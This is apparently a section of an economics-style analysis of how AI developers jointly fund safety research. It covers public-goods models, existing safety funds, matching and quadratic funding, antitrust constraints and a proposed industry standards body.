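These experiments are better evidence about what changes giving than about how much AI developers would give. A value of 0.10 for concern describes how a student treats an anonymous stranger when a few dollars are at stake. Solimine and Boosey's participants earned an average of $16.69, including $10 for turning up. An executive who funds a rival's security testing spends far more, and the money belongs to shareholders who may object. Even a manager who cares a great deal about others may run a company that can't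 act on that concern.

Competition is a more important difference. A student who gives away a token loses only that token, but a developer may also lose customers to the company it has helped. Its net concern for a rival could well be negative, for the reasons discussed under rivalry, and estimates from strangers in a laboratory cannot settle whether it is.

Companies also make fewer of the mistakes that inflate giving in the first round, because they employ people to work out what a contribution costs and who benefits from it. They may therefore behave more like players in the last round, who had gained experience and mostly stopped giving.

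For other reasons, the experiments may underestimate how much AI developers would give. The participants usually couldn't talk, make agreements or find out who the others were, and they left after an hour or two. AI developers know one another, hire one another's staff and expect to keep meeting. If giving depends as much on seeing others give as Solimine and Boosey's results suggest, companies that can check one another's contributions might sustain a fund that anonymous students would stop paying into.

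## How AI developers pay for safety research, and how well the model fits

AI developers already contribute to at least two shared funds for safety research. The older one, the AI Safety Fund, is run by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The fund started in October 2023 and amounts to more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Its money came from the four founding companies and from philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund since then. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. The first round dates from April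 2024 and the latest announcement of new grantees from December 2025, according to the Forum's *Publications* list.

The larger fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute created. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026). Its other supporters include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The fund had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. Business Today reports that a project typically receives between £50,000 and £1 million and may also get computing power and expert advice.

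These are small sums for the companies. OpenAI's gift is $7.5 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about every seven hours, and the largest developers have higher revenue. Besides contributing to these funds, developers employ their own safety researchers and publish some of the results, which adds to the shared research even when no money is transferred.

Both funds are closer to Grech's pool than to his ring, because a contributor can't steer the benefit to a favourite company. OpenAI says that its money gives it no influence over which projects the Alignment Project selects. Neither fund fits exactly, though, because the players who give in Grech's pool and ring also receive, while the two real funds mostly pay outside researchers. A developer benefits only by using what those researchers find.

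Rival developers do give each other directed help, but it tends to be work rather than money. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise, a ring of two in Grech's terms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* cites the exercise as an example of cross-testing.

### Findings that any number of developers can use

Because published research isn't divided among its readers, the per-developer return *r* can stay fixed as developers join. Apt and Schäfer's formula for the pool then becomes

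$$\alpha \ge \frac{1-r}{nr-1}.$$

| Developers | Total benefit of one unit at *r* = 0.6 | α needed at *r* = 0.6 | α needed if the multiplier stays at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The last column describes a fund that buys separate work for each company. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund look much more like the third column, so they should become easier to fill as the industry grows, if developers care at least a little about each rival.

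Companies don't all benefit equally from a finding, however. A better way to monitor models on a company's own servers is worth little to a developer that lets customers download its models. Let $r_k$ be what developer *k* gets from one unit of research. With fixed weights, developer *i* pays if

$$c\,r_i+\sum_{k\neq i}w_{ik}\,r_k\;\ge\;c,$$

so its average return, weighted by how much it cares about each company, must be at least its own weight. When all the returns are equal, this is the pool's usual threshold. When one rival gets everything, it is the condition for a directed gift. Most research falls in between.

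It then matters again whom a developer cares about. Suppose a unit of research brings 0.2 to company A, 1.6 to B and 0.4 to each of the other three, for the same total of 3. If A puts a weight of 0.6 on its own payoff and 0.4 on B's, the left-hand side is 0.12 + 0.64 = 0.76 and A pays. If A spreads the 0.4 evenly over all four rivals, the left-hand side is only 0.4 and A doesn't pay. In the equal pool, A would be exactly at the threshold either way.

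### Gifts that help only one company

Grech's use of the same multiplier for both mechanisms may favour the ring, since help for a single company may well be worth less in total than research that everyone can use. Suppose a directed unit brings its recipient only *q* = 2, while a unit in the pool is still worth 3 to the five developers together. If each developer cares only about itself and its neighbour, it gives in the ring at own weights up to *q*/(*q* + 1), or about 0.67, which is still above the pool's limit of 0.6. With own weights of 0.65, all five give in the ring, for a total payoff of 10, but none gives to the pool, which leaves the total at 5.

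Developers with more concern for their neighbours could fund either the pool or direct gifts, but the weaker mechanism can keep them from using the better one. If a developer puts a weight of 0.55 on itself and 0.45 on its neighbour, a unit paid into the pool raises its utility by 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05, while a unit given to the neighbour raises it by 2 × 0.45 − 0.55 = 0.35. With both options open, all five choose the gift and end with 2 each, although they would all prefer that everyone paid into the pool and ended with 3. No developer that cares about a single rival would choose the pool over the gift at these returns, because it would need an own weight of at most 0.6 to want to pay in at all and at least 0.7 to prefer the pool to the gift.

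Publishing the results of a directed gift removes much of this conflict. Suppose each company tests its neighbour's models and then publishes the method, and publication is worth 0.3 to each of the other four companies, including the one that did the testing. A unit of testing is now worth 3.2 in total, slightly more than a unit in the pool. Publication also gives developers who are more selfish a reason to test. A developer with an own weight of 0.7 would not have tested its neighbour's models in private, because 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 is less than 0.7. With publication it gets 0.3 back, which adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and raises the total to 0.81, so it does the testing. But a published test may expose the tested company's weaknesses to customers, so the recipient might refuse the gift.

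### Why giving is neither full nor zero

The linear pool's all-or-nothing prediction plainly doesn't fit the companies, and diminishing returns are the most natural explanation. Suppose that when *F* million dollars go to shared research, each of five developers gets a benefit worth $2\sqrt{F}$ million. The next dollar is then worth $1/\sqrt{F}$ to each developer and $5/\sqrt{F}$ to the group. The group should spend 25 million, the point at which the next dollar is worth one dollar to the group. Self-interested developers stop at 1 million, when the next dollar is worth one dollar to whoever pays it. Developers who put a weight of 0.6 on their own payoff and divide the remaining 0.4 evenly among their rivals stop at about 2.8 million.

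The size of the real funds therefore doesn't show whether their contributors care about one another. A contributor could also give to improve its reputation, or to gain goodwill with a government that might regulate it.

Returns might also diminish because the research is a search for methods that work. The Alignment Project covers fields as far apart as economics, cryptography and cognitive science, and OpenAI argued that outside teams should explore ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. If each of 60 projects independently had a 2 percent chance of finding a method good enough for everybody, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70 percent. Another 60 projects would raise it to 91 percent, a gain of only 21 points.

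In the extreme case, only the best effort counts, which economists call a "best-shot" public good. Suppose one project costs a whole unit and brings each of the five developers 0.6, but a second project adds nothing. With fixed weights, a developer whose own weight is below 0.6 will pay if nobody else does and won't if somebody else does. There are five equilibria of this kind, one for each possible payer, and the payer ends with 0.6 while the others have 1.6. With Cobb-Douglas utility, developers are less willing to pay because the payer ends up with less than everyone else. A developer would then volunteer only if its own weight were below about 0.48.

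A pool can help by splitting the cost. If each of five companies pledges 0.2 and gets its money back unless all five pledge, each ends with 1.4 when the project goes ahead and 1 when it doesn't, so even self-interested companies would be willing to pledge. The pool can still fail, because a company has no reason to pledge if it expects two others to refuse.

Other kinds of safety depend on the weakest effort. If thieves steal a dangerous model from whichever company guards it worst, better security at the other four protects nobody. Suppose each company has one unit to spend on security and gets back 1.5 times whatever the least careful company spends. If all spend everything, each ends with 1.5, and no company gains by cutting back. If none spends anything, each keeps its one unit, and no company gains by starting alone. The companies need confidence that the others will do their part, rather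 than more concern for one another, so being able to inspect one another's security may do more good than a fund.

Money still helps if one company can't afford good security. Once the other four have paid for theirs, a gift to the weakest company protects all five, so it works like a payment into the pool. If each unit is worth 0.6 to every company, the condition for giving is the same as for the pool, an own weight of at most 0.6. Here a directed gift has an advantage over general research, although a recipient that expects help may neglect its own security, as in Buchanan's dilemma.

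### Matching contributions from outside

A government or foundation can make up for developers' lack of concern for one another by adding to what they give. If it adds a fraction *m* to each unit paid into the linear pool, a developer gives when its own weight is at most $r(1+m)$. Without a match, five developers who each have an own weight of 0.7 give nothing, because their return is only 0.6. A match of one sixth raises the return to 0.7, exactly the threshold, and any larger match leads them to give in full.

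| Own weight of all five | Match needed per unit given | Cost of the match at full giving | Developers' total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 0 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3.33 | 25 |

Even purely self-interested developers respond to a conditional donation. If the outside donor gave the same 3.33 to research without conditions, the developers would keep their own money and end with 15 instead of 25.

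Matching has to be far more generous when returns diminish. In the example where the best total is 25 million, an outside donor that adds four dollars to every dollar gets self-interested developers to give 5 million and pays 20 million itself. If it gave the 20 million unconditionally, the developers would add nothing, because the next dollar would be worth only about 22 cents to each of them. This gives governments a reason to match companies' contributions rather than give first, though contributors who value the act of giving would cut back less.

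A fixed match works badly when the donor doesn't know which projects are widely useful. If the match multiplies every contribution by five, a company will spend the donor's money on a project that benefits nobody else, until another dollar of funding is worth only 20 cents to the company.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose a match that adjusts itself. If donor *i* gives $g_i$ to a project, the project receives

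$$F=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{g_i}\Big)^2 .$$

The formula subsidises a project heavily when many donors support it and not at all when only one does. If one company gives 5, the project gets only that 5. If five companies give 1 each, the project gets 25, of which the matching fund supplies 20.

To see why this works, consider what a small extra contribution achieves. For each extra dollar from donor *i*, the project's funding rises by $\sum_j\sqrt{g_j}/\sqrt{g_i}$ dollars. A self-interested donor stops when the value to it of that increase has fallen to one dollar, which means that a dollar of funding is worth

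$$\frac{\sqrt{g_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{g_j}}$$

to that donor. Added up over all the donors, these fractions come to exactly one. A further dollar of research is therefore worth a dollar to the group, which is the condition for the best level of funding. In the example, each developer gives 1 million and the total reaches the optimal 25 million.

Trout suggests using this formula for AI safety research. Under his proposal, the government would require developers to buy indemnity against uninsurable disasters. They would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how risky surveyed experts judged it to be, and the fees would supply the matching fund. Developers and their research partners would propose projects, each developer would choose which to support, and the formula would determine the government's share. Trout argues that the projects would need little vetting because developers would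 want research that lowers their future fees. He acknowledges that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

The source of the matching money affects how much research gets funded. Buterin and colleagues first assume that donors ignore the cost of the match. If the five developers had to cover it in equal shares and took that into account, they would fund only 7.7 million of research instead of 25 million. Trout's fees depend on risk, not on how much the match pays out, so this should be less of a problem in his scheme.

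The proof also assumes that donors are selfish. If they care about one another, each already counts part of the others' benefit when deciding what to give, but the formula subsidises the project as though they had counted none of it. The table shows the results for the example, with the value to the five developers minus all spending, including the match, in brackets. The middle row uses a compromise that Buterin and colleagues describe for donors with a limited matching budget, in which half of each project's funding follows the quadratic formula and half is unmatched.

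| Matching rule | Research funded by self-interested developers | Research funded at an own weight of 0.6, with even concern |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 1 (9) | 2.8 (13.9) |
| Half quadratic | 9 (21) | 25 (25) |
| Full quadratic | 25 (25) | 69.4 (13.9) |

All figures are in millions. With the full formula, developers that care about one another fund nearly three times too much, and the last dollar is worth only 60 cents to the five of them together. The net value is the same as with no match at all. That exact tie is a coincidence of the numbers, but the full formula also overfunds with other numbers when developers care about one another. With five similar developers that care equally about each rival, the right share for the quadratic part is $(5c-1)/4$, which falls from one for selfish developers to zero for developers that weigh all five companies equally. Hostile developers fund too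 little under the full formula, which would fund only 6.8 million if each developer valued a rival's dollar at −0.12 of its own.

A funder therefore has to know something about how much the developers care about one another's payoffs, which quadratic funding was supposed to make unnecessary. Overfunding seems the smaller worry among competitors, who probably care little about one another's payoffs. And 69 million is too much only if the research helps nobody but the five developers. If it also protects the public, the optimum is higher than 25 million.

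Collusion looks more dangerous with so few donors. Suppose each of five companies has a private project that helps only itself. If each company gives one unit to its own project, each project gets 1. If they agree to split their units evenly over all five projects, each project gets $(5\sqrt{0.2})^2=5$, of which the matching fund pays 4. A single company that could pose as several donors would gain in the same way. Trout would punish or prevent both, but collusive swaps would be hard to tell from honest mutual support, because AI companies also have good reasons to fund one another's safety work.

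### What competition law allows

Companies that want to pool research money must also worry about antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even when that fear has little legal basis. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what was allowed.

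A fund for outside research carries fairly low antitrust risk. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, current and former US officials have said that existing law allows properly designed safety cooperation. A 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission offers a model. The agencies considered sharing technical information about threats unlikely to cause trouble, in contrast to sharing information about prices, output, customers or strategy. The Frontier Model Forum's members have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025.

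Agreements about how fast to develop models, or when to release them, carry more legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that the US law protecting joint research ventures only partly covers such agreements. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that combining regulation with an exemption would protect the leading companies from newcomers.

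On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint relies heavily on public statements by the companies' leaders, so an agreement may be hard to prove. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough or companies needed clearer guidance from the agencies.

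A research pool could break competition law even if its members never discussed slowing down. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers would be doing the equivalent if the members of a fund promised to spend a fixed amount on safety and no more, or to adopt only the measures they had all approved. A fund avoids this problem if it sets a minimum contribution and leaves members free to exceed it, a design that the theory of underfunding also supports.

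### A standards body that its members pay for

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon share the cost of a safety standards body, a larger expense than either fund. Their working group had met several times since July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on the idea, which came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted the body to test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that its funding would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

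*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The article relies on reporting by The Information, which Stan had not verified independently. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. By late September they hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody had yet explained how it would enforce them. Several developers also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September that commits them to meet regularly about safety standards, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

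A body that charges its members a fee is neither a voluntary pool nor a ring of gifts. Each developer chooses whether to join, but must pay its unit if it does. This stops members from free riding, but not developers who stay outside. In the running example, suppose three of the five developers join and each pays its whole unit. Each member ends with 1.8, and each outsider with 2.8. A self-interested member would leave, because the other two would still gain by continuing to pay, and it would then have 2.2 instead of 1.8. Once two members remain, neither leaves, because the other would then stop paying and both would end with 1 instead of 1.2. Only two of the five developers pay, and the five payoffs total 9.

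One remedy is the rule in the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study, under which nobody pays until everybody has signed. Each of the five companies then chooses between a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 1, so even a selfish company signs. But a single reluctant developer can block the arrangement, and AI developers in several countries are unlikely to sign together.

The other remedy is to give members something that outsiders lack. If a certificate from the body were worth more than 0.4 to each of the three members, none would want to leave. Customers, insurers or governments might well value it that highly. Competitors outside the body would then be at a disadvantage. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had this in mind when he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting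 those companies write them. Admitting any developer on the same terms would partly answer his objection, if small companies could afford the fee.
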